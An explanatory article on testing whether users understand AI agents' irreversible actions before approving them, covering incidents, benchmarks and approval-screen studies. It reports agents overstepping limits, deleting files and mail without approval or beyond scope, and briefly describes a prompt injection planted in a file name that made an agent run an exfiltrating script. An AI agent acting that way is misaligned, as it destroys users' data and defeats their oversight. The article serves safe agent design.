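# Checking that users understood before an AI agent takes irreversible actions

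## Approval and understanding: what the check is for

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by operating other software. The model itself only produces text. When a step requires a tool, such as a file editor, web browser or payment service, the model writes a structured request (a tool call). A surrounding program, the harness, executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which an agent repeats this cycle hundreds of times, with the same privileges on the computer as the user. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides an agent's tools into read tools, which retrieve information such as the contents of an inbox, and write tools, which delete a file, run a command or click on the screen. Write tools carry more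 risk, though a read can also do harm if it exposes a password.

Because models make mistakes, most harnesses can pause before a tool call and send the user an approval request, a message asking them to allow or refuse one action. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, makes these requests in manual mode before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. The user usually answers with a keypress, which can record that they approved the action but not what they believed they were approving.

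A comprehension check is any step that tests whether a person understood the facts that matter to the decision, rather than asking them whether they did. People's own reports of understanding seem unreliable here. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) studied how software practitioners make permission decisions. In its survey, 73.0% of respondents believed they fully understood their agents' behavior and only 0.9% reported no understanding, but almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding. Surveys and interviews are different methods, so the gap does not directly measure overconfidence. Still, if an agent asks "Do you understand?", most people will probably say yes whether or not they do.

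### What makes an action irreversible

An irreversible action is one whose effects the user cannot undo, or can undo only by spending time, effort or money out of proportion to the task. Some actions are irreversible for any user, such as leaking a password that an attacker then reads. Whether many other actions can be undone depends on who the user is and how their computer is set up.

In February 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to organize his wife's desktop. The agent asked permission to delete "temporary Microsoft Office files", Davidov agreed, and 15 years of family photos disappeared, according to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* lists the case as Davidov's allegation. The deletion went through the terminal, bypassing the Mac's Trash, and standard recovery tools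 failed, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. Davidov recovered the photos only because Apple's support staff pointed him to a recovery feature of iCloud Drive.

A deletion can also destroy the means of undoing it. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* covered a developer's complaint in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The developer's project used Git, which stores earlier versions of files so that people can restore them. InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026) reports that the deletion removed the stored versions too, and that Git could still list thousands of file names but had nothing to restore.

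Zhong and colleagues give a rough idea of how common each situation is. Among the cases of file damage by agents where they could establish recoverability, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort (restoring from backups, for example) and 40% were unrecoverable. The 40% are irreversible on any definition. How many of the 29% should also count as irreversible depends on what the user had asked for, because a tidier folder isn't worth a day spent restoring backups.

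### A shared drive with 310 contracts

In an invented case, the owner of a small firm asks an agent to free space on the firm's shared drive. The agent examines the drive and shows the owner the request "Delete 1,240 files to free space?", with one button to allow and one to refuse.

A material fact is a fact about the action that could lead this person to refuse or change it. The owner's decision has four:

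- The agent will delete the 1,240 files. It will not archive them or move them elsewhere.
- 310 of the files are the only copies of signed contracts.
- The drive keeps no version history, so nobody can restore a file from it afterwards.
- The owner's colleagues lose the files too.

The request is accurate, but it includes only the first of these facts. An approval is informed when the person giving it knows the consequences that could have changed their decision. Unless the owner already knows about the contracts, clicking "allow" is not an informed approval. The consequence statement, the short text that describes what will be different after the action, should have mentioned them. The request does include one consequence, "to free space," but that is the one she asked for.

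Many other facts, such as the file formats or the exact command, would only make the request longer. Whether a fact is material also depends on the person. An owner who knows that all 310 contracts belong to a business she sold decades ago might reasonably not care that they are the only copies.

### Three ways to lose the contracts

The owner can lose the contracts against her wishes because the agent never asked, because she approved without reading, or because she read the request and misunderstood it. A comprehension check helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

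Agents that never ask are common in the public record. Zhong and colleagues list a case in which Claude Code permanently deleted a folder without confirmation, and another in which GitHub's Copilot deleted a directory instead of renaming it, destroying a full day's work. Telling the agent to ask first does not reliably prevent this. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest deletions in her inbox and wait for her approval. The harness appears to have dropped the instruction from the model's context while condensing a large volume of mail, and the agent began deleting. Zhong and colleagues found that an instruction was lost from context in 28 of their reports. SmarterArticles also cites tests, published in October 2026 by researchers at Northeastern University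 and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority granted by their users in 19.2% of runs.

Sometimes the agent does not ask for approval because the user or the vendor has set it up that way. Claude Code now starts interactive terminal sessions in an "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. A comprehension check is part of an approval request, so it cannot happen when no request reaches a person. When an agent does not ask, a block in the harness can help by holding a deletion until a person answers.

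Approving a prompt without reading it is a different problem. One user in Zhong and colleagues' collection watched Claude repeatedly remove configuration files during a programming session, having approved every removal without reading the prompt. Being careful elsewhere does not seem to prevent this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who did not, so ignorance of the danger is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported. Habituation, the decline in attention to a recurring message, is probably part of the explanation.

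A comprehension check can help here. If the owner has to say how many of the files are sole copies before the "allow" button works, she has a reason to look. But she can still guess, and every extra step adds to the load that made people stop reading.

Comprehension checks exist to catch misunderstandings. Suppose the owner reads every word of "Delete 1,240 files to free space?" but wrongly assumes, from years of using her own laptop, that deleted files go to a recycle bin. Her behavior doesn't reveal the mistake. Asking her "If a colleague needs one of these files next week, can anyone restore it?" could reveal it. This is a comprehension question, meaning a question about the action that has a known right answer. Teach-back could also reveal the mistake. It means asking the person to explain the matter in their own words, correcting any errors, and asking again.

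All of this assumes that the agent has the facts right, and it may not. Davidov seems to have fully understood the request he saw, but the request was wrong. By the agent's own account, in a screenshot that Futurism quoted, its script had run a delete command on a folder that the agent had wrongly treated as separate and empty. In the case of the 48,218 files, the agent had failed to recognize 614 folders as pointers to the developer's live data. A comprehension check compares the person's beliefs with the agent's account of the action, so a person who shares the agent's mistake will pass the check and the files will still be deleted.

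### How large the problem is

The best available count comes from Zhong and colleagues, who analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most are issues that users filed on GitHub. The reports cover 13 harnesses and comprise 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated impact. The researchers identified the model as a cause in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and user review in 105, and a report can have several causes.

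Of the 105 reports, 80 involved automatic approval, where the user had switched off approval requests, often because there were hundreds per session. Prompts too uninformative to judge were involved in 31. These add up to 111, so at least six reports involved both.

A comprehension check and a better consequence statement would apply most directly to the 31, about 11% of the reports. They would not help with the 80 as they stand. The two groups may not be entirely separate, though, since Zhong and colleagues argue that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. If so, rarer and clearer requests might keep some of those users from turning them off. This is a plausible inference from the reports, but it can't be tested with them.

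These numbers are weak evidence of how often approvals go wrong in general, because the collection doesn't count approvals that ended well and covers only files, not payments or messages to customers. It probably also undercounts misunderstanding, since someone who misreads a clear request is more likely to blame themselves than to file a bug report.

One of the cases behind the 31 shows that a user can know exactly what a command means and still not know what it will do. The security company Tenable found that an attacker could plant instructions for GitHub Copilot's agent in a file name. When the agent encountered the name, it would try to run a script called setup.py. The user would be asked to approve the command "python3 setup.py", which Python programmers routinely type to install software. In this case the script sent files from the user's system to the attacker's server, but the prompt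 did not show what was in the script.

Zhong and colleagues took the same view in scoring their own experiment. They built 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as one that runs a formatter or cleans up old files, also destroys something. OpenAI's agent Codex asked the user for permission to run the commands outside its restricted environment, or sandbox. The researchers recorded this outcome as "asked user" but did not count it as a success, because the prompt showed the command without its hidden effects and there was no reason to think the user would have stopped it.

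### What informed consent requires

Medicine has dealt with a version of this problem for decades, though patients approve by signing rather than clicking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats valid consent as informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. Longer lists divide consent into more parts, five of which also apply when a user approves an agent's action: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, capacity and authorization.

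Disclosure corresponds to the consequence statement, and a comprehension check tests understanding. Voluntariness means that the user has a real option to refuse, which an agent weakens if it repeats a request until it gets a yes. Capacity is the ability to understand and decide, and for approval requests it depends partly on how the agent words them. The firm's owner can judge the loss of 310 contracts but may be unable to judge a line of shell code that has the same result. Authorization is the click itself. According to the Stanford entry, a person consents to an act under a certain description. Davidov authorized the deletion of temporary Office files, so on this analysis his approval never covered the photos.

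The comparison is imperfect because a patient mostly consents to risks to her own body, while the owner's click also gets rid of files that her colleagues need. Even if the owner understands what will happen, that doesn't mean her colleagues have agreed to it.

*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) separates two meanings of informed consent: autonomous authorization, in which a person knowingly permits something, and effective consent, which satisfies an institution's rules. A log entry showing that the owner clicked "allow" may be only effective consent. The book also distinguishes understanding that one is authorizing something from understanding what one is authorizing. Someone who dismisses a dialog as a routine notice doesn't realize they are authorizing anything. The owner who thinks there is a recycle bin knows they are authorizing something but misunderstands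 what it is.

The Stanford entry describes three legal standards for which facts a patient should have: those professionals customarily mention, those a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and those this particular patient would find pertinent given her own values. Material facts, as defined here, follow the third, individual standard. It is the most demanding of the three for an agent, which needs some information about what the owner cares about before it can tell her what she stands to lose.

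Philosophers disagree about whether consent requires understanding or only a fair opportunity to understand. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that a person must understand what she is authorizing, as well as being competent and acting voluntarily. Others cited in the Stanford entry reply that an investigator who has explained a study properly has done their part, even if the participant did not understand it. Which standard an approval request should meet depends largely on its purpose. If the purpose is to settle who is responsible afterwards, a clear statement of the consequences may be enough. If the purpose is to keep the owner from losing contracts she would have wanted to keep, an explanation she did not understand protects her no better than no explanation, even if she had a fair opportunity to understand it.

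## Choosing which actions need a check

If a user can easily reverse an action, it matters much less whether they understood it when they approved it. An agent can often make an action reversible in advance. It can use a soft delete, which moves a file to a trash folder and permanently deletes it only weeks later. It can take a snapshot, saving a copy of a folder or database before changing it. It can also leave an email as a draft for the user to send, or delay sending it so that the user can cancel. *Prefer undo to confirmation steps* notes that Gmail lets users undo sending by holding the message for several seconds before it goes out.

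### Undo instead of confirmation

Interface designers, including Jef Raskin, who created Apple's Macintosh project, argued for undo long before there were AI agents. Raskin made the case in his book *The Humane Interface*. According to Salon's *Undo me!* (2000), he objected to the OK/Cancel box because it slows people down when they meant what they did, and they click OK out of habit when they are about to make a mistake. Salon's writer had lost the minutes of a board meeting this way, after choosing "Delete Memo" instead of "Beam Memo" on a Palm Pilot and misreading the confirmation box as a question about beaming.

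Jef's son Aza Raskin went further in A List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*. He argues that louder warnings fail because people dismiss them faster, and he also doubts warnings that require some effort. The game Guild Wars makes players type a character's name before deleting it, and Raskin thinks this draws their attention to the typing and away from whether they want to lose the character. This is a designer's argument and no experiment supports it, but it raises a reasonable worry about comprehension checks. A question the user can answer by copying a word from the screen would have the same weakness.

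Another advantage of undo is that it still works if the agent has its facts wrong, as in the case of Nick Davidov's family photos, where a comprehension check would not have helped.

However, someone has to notice the mistake in time. One reader of Raskin's article commented that people almost always realize within a second or two that they have destroyed their work, which may be true of someone who has just pressed the wrong key. But the owner of the small firm with 310 contracts on its shared drive might not learn of the loss until a colleague needs one months later, so a ten-second undo button wouldn't help her. Keeping the files in a trash folder for 30 days might not be long enough either, and it wouldn't free any space in the meantime. It would probably be better for the agent to copy the 310 contracts somewhere safe and delete only the other 930 files.

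### Where undo is impossible

*Forgive the User*, a page of interface guidelines, recommends asking for confirmation only before actions that are very dangerous and can't be undone, because people learn to ignore frequent confirmations.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. There must be a full record of the earlier state. The user or agent must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An email to a customer fails the third condition as soon as the customer receives it, even if they never read it and the sender can delete the stored copy.

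A payment may be only partly reversible. Some agent systems plan a compensating action, such as a refund, for each step in advance. *POLAR* (2026) traces this approach to database research. Waghmare and Sufi classify an action as "compensable" if the user can reach an acceptable result at a known and limited cost. Their other classes are actions with no effect, restorable actions, actions that are hard to recover from, and irreversible actions. The definition of "irreversible" used here covers their irreversible class and much of their hard-to-recover class.

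Restoring a snapshot can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, and then someone else did. Restoring the snapshot erased the other person's work every time. A procedure that merged the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file alone when they were on the same line. Having a backup is therefore not enough to make an action on a shared drive reversible.

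It's also hard to tell in advance which class an action belongs to, partly because the same action can have different results. Closing a browser tab with an unsaved draft lost the text in some combinations of browser and editor but not in others. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents use and labeled 115 of them irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were more cautious.

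For now, most agents can't undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had a way to undo effects outside the agent. Even good backups might not reduce approval requests much. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded agent runs that contained no attacks and found that their policy would have asked for approval 1,904 times. Simulating backups before additions to private files removed only one of these requests, because only one action met the conditions. Agents therefore still need a way to choose which of the remaining actions to check.

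### When a check is worth its cost

A comprehension check is worth adding to an approval request when its expected benefit is greater than its expected cost:

q · d · L > c + (1 − q) · f · D

- q is the chance that the user's approval rests on a misunderstanding.
- d is the chance that the check catches the misunderstanding.
- L is the loss if the misunderstood action goes ahead.
- c is the cost of the user's time.
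- f is the chance that the check blocks a sound action, for example because a user who understood it perfectly well misreads the question.
- D is the cost of blocking a sound action.

The check prevents a loss only if there is a misunderstanding and the check catches it, so the left side multiplies q, d and L. The user incurs c with every check. When there is no misunderstanding (probability 1 − q), there is also a chance f of losing D.

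Suppose q is 0.05, d is 0.5, c is $0.50, f is 0.05 and D is $10. These numbers are invented, but they seem reasonable for a short question. If replacing the lost contracts would cost the owner $4,000, the expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.5 × $4,000 = $100. The expected cost is $0.50 + 0.95 × 0.05 × $10, or about $0.98, so the agent should check. If the files are worth only $20, the expected benefit is $0.50, so the agent should skip the check. The break-even point is a loss of about $39.

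For large losses, the result doesn't depend much on the exact probabilities. With $4,000 at stake, the check would still be worthwhile if only one approval in 1,000 rested on a misunderstanding. This helps because q is probably the hardest number to estimate. In a log, an approval based on a misunderstanding looks the same as an informed one. A rough estimate of L will often be enough, but some losses, such as 15 years of family photos, are hard to put in dollars. In the owner's case, L should also include what her colleagues lose.

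The rule also shows how reliable an undo has to be before it can replace a check. Suppose a trash folder lets the owner recover the contracts nine times out of ten, at a cost of $5 in time. The expected loss from a misunderstood deletion falls from $4,000 to about $405, and the check's expected benefit falls to about $10, which is still ten times its cost. The check stops being worthwhile only if the undo works more than 99% of the time.

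This kind of reasoning dates back to at least 1999, when Eric Horvitz proposed using decision theory to choose between acting and engaging the user (cited in Wang, Liu and Wang, *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, 2026). *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds privacy to the list of costs. It also includes a constraint that seems right here too: an agent that doesn't know whether it has authorization may ask but not act, however favorable the calculation. The rule above therefore covers only whether to test the user's understanding, and doesn't let an agent skip the approval request when that test isn't worthwhile.

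### The cost of one check to the others

So far the rule treats each check separately, but all checks draw on the same user's attention. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* describes every unnecessary interaction as a negative externality, meaning that it harms everything else that needs the user's attention. In the rule, d falls as the number of checks grows. A user who has answered thirty trivial questions is more likely to guess at the thirty-first, which is one form of habituation.

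Suppose the agent is considering a second check, on an action where $100 is at stake. The check has an expected benefit of $2.50 and a direct cost of $0.98, so it appears worth adding. But suppose it also makes the owner slightly less attentive, so that d for the $4,000 deletion falls from 0.50 to 0.49. That adds a cost of 0.05 × 0.01 × $4,000 = $2, bringing the total to $2.98, so the second check is no longer worth adding. Someone who looks only at the $100 action would miss this added cost.

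This suggests reserving checks for the actions with the largest possible losses, even when actions with smaller losses would pass the test individually. How quickly d falls has to be measured, and it probably differs a lot between users.

When one person oversees several agents, each check also takes time from the others. Wang and colleagues modeled agents that can search for missing information, ask a shared human, or continue with other work. They proved that no ranking of questions based on each agent's situation alone is optimal, because answering one question delays the rest. Their policy, which estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, reduced costs by an average of 18–31% on synthetic cases compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the human always answers correctly. It probably understates the harm of asking too much, because it includes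 the delay that extra questions cause but not the careless answers.

In their model, an agent can keep looking for an answer while its question is pending, and withdraw the question if it finds one. Before asking the owner about the contracts, the agent could search her other drives for copies. If it found all 310, it might not need to ask.

### How current systems decide

Most existing systems use simpler rules. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Before each action, an "action guard" looks up the label the developer gave that type of action. Actions labelled as never irreversible, such as scrolling, go ahead, while those labelled as always irreversible, such as uploading a file, need the user's approval. Many actions, such as clicking a button, could be either, so a language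 model decides whether the user needs to approve them.

In a study with 12 users, six considered the request for approval unnecessary when the agent was only adding items to a shopping cart. Participants did want to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, and two preferred more approvals than were strictly needed. The study was small and covered a single session, but these preferences broadly match the decision rule, since a wrong item in a cart does almost no harm until someone pays for it. The guard's labels reflect irreversibility but not directly how much the user could lose. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by both. The guard also only asks the user to approve or reject an action, without testing whether they understood it.

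Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a more formal approach to deciding when an agent should pause during a long task for the user to inspect its work. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When the result was wrong, participants usually went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there. Checking early can shorten both the search and the redoing, but it may interrupt the user unnecessarily.

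Their model gives each step a probability of being correct. For each possible position of the next checkpoint, it adds up the time to confirm the work, the expected time to find and redo a faulty step, and the expected time for the rest of the task. An algorithm works backwards from the final step to find the checkpoint schedule with the lowest expected total time. Even if each step is 90% likely to be correct, an agent gets through ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time.

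The researchers then tested these schedules on 48 people in a simulated environment with errors planted at chosen points. Compared with checking only at the end, intermediate checks reduced the average time per task by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 participants preferred them. Intermediate checks shortened tasks with an early error by about 29% but lengthened those with a late error by 4.5%.

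These results are encouraging about interrupting users, but they don't apply directly to irreversible actions. The only downside the model counts is lost time, and it assumes that the agent can always redo a faulty step. Deleting the only copy of a file can't be undone, so that check has to come before the action, however reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions. The model also assumes that a user who inspects an error will recognize it (d = 1 in the decision rule), but in the researchers' preliminary study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

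### Whether models know when to ask

A developer could also leave the choice to the model. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests how well this works with 156 short scenarios, each consisting of an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, request missing information or refuse. The core of the benchmark is 48 matched pairs meant to differ in only one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action is either to move a thumbnail to the trash or to delete it permanently. Other pairs vary the stakes, who will see the result, or whether the user asked for the action. Three computer science students labeled the scenarios for comparison.

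The ten models responded most strongly to scope. When the user hadn't asked for the action, the share of trials in which a model chose to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. The effect of irreversibility varied much more, from 17 to 63 points, and the effect of stakes ranged from 0 to 65. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference, which is a concern if disclosure can't be undone. The estimates for individual features are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

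Agreement with the students was a poor guide to whether a model responded to these differences. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a keyword rule that asks for permission when it finds certain risky words. The rule agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models responded in the expected direction in 46–71% of pairs.

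Most worryingly, every model asked less often when it had to do the task itself than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of trials when judging, but in only 4.2% when it had tools and a task to complete. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action written out. Still, a developer who tests a model by asking "Should you check with the user here?" will probably overestimate how often it checks when doing a task.

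When Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy that settled each case, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on cases where they should act and on cases where they should ask) was at least 97%. The cases were mostly synthetic and newer models may behave differently, but the result is a fairly good reason to write down which actions need a check instead of relying on the model's judgment.

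An agent may also not realize that it needs to ask anything. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 48 tasks with five models and four harnesses, leaving out or blurring parts of the instructions. When the limits on what agents were allowed to do were vague or missing, agents completed almost as many tasks as when the limits were clear, but the share of runs that respected those limits fell by 73 percentage points. The researchers estimate that most of these violations would still have happened if the agents' questions had been answered.

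### What practitioners consider

The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also weigh scope heavily. Of the 107 who answered its questions about permissions, 81.3% were more likely to grant a request when its scope was clearly bounded, and 67.3% were less likely to grant one that didn't fit the task. But an agent can go beyond its task while staying inside the area it has permission to change. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too.

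Scope can help an agent estimate q. If an action is outside what the user asked for, the user has probably not thought about its consequences and is more likely to misjudge them when the agent asks for approval. An action that follows directly from the instruction is less likely to surprise the user, although its side effects still can, as with the contracts.

Practitioners' views on deletion are closer to a judgment about L. In the survey, 69.2% of respondents were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant its other requests, and 23.4% would never allow it. One interviewee asks the agent to justify a deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete the item personally. They also rely on backups and Git to recover from mistakes.

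Refusing all deletions is probably too strict, since many deleted files are easy to restore. The study similarly argues that prompts should not treat a deletion the user can easily reverse as being as risky as an irreversible change to the system. It proposes that a permission prompt show whether the user can undo the action, and how. Tools could then reserve stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse.

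## Stating the consequences the person has to grasp

Once an agent has chosen an action to check, its approval request needs to state the consequences. This statement usually has to supply most of the facts relevant to the decision, because users who have delegated a task often know little about what the agent has done.

### Why the user starts with little context

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) measured how well people understand work that an agent did for them. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe played on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The other half used a chatbot that helped only with syntax, so they had to write the code themselves.

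The students with the agent met more of the game's requirements and finished sooner. The researchers then asked every student up to 12 questions about their own code. For one type of question, students saw two snippets that did the same thing and picked the one that came from their code. Agent users were right 59% of the time, not much better than guessing, while the other students were right 96% of the time. Agent users were also worse at identifying what a piece of their code was for (63% against 86%). They did worse on both types of question even though the agent had shown them its edits and summarized its work.

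The two groups did about equally well on one type of question, which asked how the game would behave if a particular piece of code changed. Agent users scored 74% and the others 75%. These questions may have been too easy, or agent users may have understood how the website behaved without knowing its code. The second explanation would favor consequence statements, because a user approving an action needs to know what will change but usually doesn't need to know how the agent's script works.

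The students' ratings of their own understanding tracked their scores moderately well, which is better than the gap between survey and interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* would lead us to expect from self-reports. But the students had spent up to 50 minutes on the code and could play the game in a preview. The owner of the shared drive may not have opened the folder in years, and she can't preview what happens when she needs a contract that no longer exists.

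### From a tool call to a consequence statement

The tool call behind the owner's request might look like this:

`delete_files(list="cleanup.txt", permanent=true)`

The consequences also depend on what is on the drive, so the harness can't work them out from the call alone. It can count the files on the list, search for other copies, and check whether the drive keeps earlier versions and who else has access. For other tools, it would look up things like how many people are on a mailing list or whether a seller gives refunds.

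This produces far more facts than anyone wants to read, including every file's name, size, format and date. The agent should keep only the material ones. To find them, it can adapt a question from guidance on medical research. *Key Information and Facilitating Understanding in Informed Consent* (2024), a draft by the US Food and Drug Administration and the Office for Human Research Protections, suggests asking which aspects of a study will probably be unfamiliar to participants or differ from what they expect. The owner expects the files to disappear from the folder, so the agent can mention that briefly. But she also expects a recycle bin, so the agent has to tell her there isn't one.

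The irreversible effect should come first because some users will read only one line. US rules for federally supported research require consent information to begin with a "concise and focused presentation of the key information". The FDA recommends putting the most important elements at the start and, if possible, the main risks on the first page. The opening section can leave out less important risks if it refers readers to the complete list. An agent could likewise link to all 1,240 file names.

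Counts and names are better than general descriptions. "310 signed contracts" gives the owner an idea of the scale, while "some business documents" could mean three old invoices. Naming one or two of the contracts helps her recognize what she would lose and catch the agent's mistakes. If Claude Cowork's request to Nick Davidov had given the folder's name and the number of photos in it, instead of describing "temporary Microsoft Office files", he might well have refused.

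The agent should also tell the user what it could not find out. Otherwise the user may assume that it looked and found nothing. The FDA generally considers the possibility of unknown risks to be key information in trials of new medical products. For example, the agent might not be able to tell whether the contracts still matter, which is important for the owner to know.

With these changes, the request could read:

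> If you allow this, you and your colleagues will permanently lose 310 signed contracts, including the office lease and the Hartley supply agreement. These are the only copies, and the drive keeps no earlier versions.
>
> The agent will also delete 930 other files, mostly old installers and duplicate photos.
>
> The agent could not tell whether any of the contracts are still in force.
>
> *Delete only the other 930 files / Delete all 1,240 files / Cancel / See the full list*

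This is just over 60 words, compared with six in "Delete 1,240 files to free space?". The first sentence also states the conclusion for the owner. "The drive has no version history" and "310 files have no other copy" are both accurate, but she would have to combine them to realize that nobody could get the contracts back. The US research rules similarly require that consent information not "merely provide lists of isolated facts".

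The first button offers an alternative that the original request didn't mention. FDA recommends including alternatives in key information. The owner would probably choose the one offered here, because she can get most of what she wanted without losing anything she needs.

The FDA still lists the guidance as a draft, and its recommendations are not binding. They also apply to decisions people make over days, with a doctor available to answer questions. A consent form's key information can run to a few pages, which is far too long for an approval request.

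### How much simpler wording helps

Researchers have tested simplified consent forms in randomized trials since at least 1969. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent, including quizzes, videos, longer discussions and 22 revised forms. Most of the revised forms had shorter or plainer text, and some also had pictures or a new layout.

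When 11 of the trials of revised forms were pooled, understanding improved by an average of 1.73 standard deviations. Taken literally, this would mean that a typical reader of a revised form understood it better than about 96% of readers understood the ordinary one. That is hard to believe as a general result, and results varied widely between trials. The average improvement was 2.23 standard deviations in the eight trials where people only imagined joining a study. It was 0.57 in the three that involved real studies, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 1.19, so there may have been no improvement in those three.

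Only nine of the 22 revised forms improved understanding significantly. In the 1969 trial, hospital employees who read a shorter form scored 67%, while those who read the original scored 45%. But when researchers rewrote a form for cancer patients at a seventh-grade reading level, scores rose only from 69% to 72%, which could easily be chance.

The real studies seem more relevant to approval requests, because the owner really would lose her contracts. They suggest that plainer wording helps somewhat, but not reliably. The review covers trials only up to September 2010 and leaves open whether shorter forms are better than longer ones. The forms it compared mostly gave the same facts in different words, whereas the original approval request left most of them out.

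### Four versions of an approval request

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the effect of adding facts from the effect of organizing them. The experiment concerns actions that look harmless unless the user knows what the agent did earlier. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so a request that describes only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

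The researchers designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, to make the connection visible. The screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, followed by the file's history and the exact tool, file and recipient of the pending action. A short consequence statement directly above the buttons explains that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. The reviewer can open the recorded steps behind this statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction.

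In the study, 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media each used one of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, for a total of 960. In half of the cases, the proposed action broke the user's restrictions.

Hossain and colleagues measured two approval rates. The unsafe approval rate is how often reviewers approve actions that go against the user's wishes, and the legitimate approval rate is how often they approve actions that match those wishes. Both are necessary because a screen so alarming that reviewers refuse every action would have an unsafe approval rate of zero but be useless.

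| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The description plus the tool's exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The above, plus the user's restriction and every step in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
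| Cumulative Consent Ledger | The same facts as the log, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People using the conventional prompt approved more than half of the actions they should have refused. The unsafe approval rate was 30.8 percentage points lower with the ledger, and 22.5 of those points came from the first two steps, which added information. Comprehension was 24.6 points higher, with 19.6 of those points coming from the added information.

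The last step reorganized the facts around consequences without adding any, and its benefit is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimate that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval, the range that their model gives a 95% chance of containing the true difference, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They estimate that comprehension improved by 5.1 points, with an interval from −4.1 to 14.8. Both intervals include zero, so the study does not establish either benefit, but with only 20 people per screen, it could have missed a real one.

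The evidence that the ledger saves time is a little better. Decisions took about 5.4 seconds less with the ledger than with the log, though the interval (0.1 to 11.0 seconds) only just excludes zero. Participants found both screens much more demanding than the conventional prompt.

The ledger did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such actions with each screen. The researchers suspect that a single statement is too compressed for these cases and that a diagram or step-by-step explanation might work better. The owner's request is simpler because all its material facts are about the current state of the drive.

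Even with the ledger, participants got almost a fifth of the comprehension questions wrong and approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions. A comprehension check is therefore still necessary when the consequences are stated well.

### The cost of refusing legitimate actions

The approval rate for legitimate requests fell from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the ledger. The difference is seven decisions out of 120, so it could be chance. If it is real, it could matter a lot outside the experiment, where far fewer than half of an agent's requests would be unsafe.

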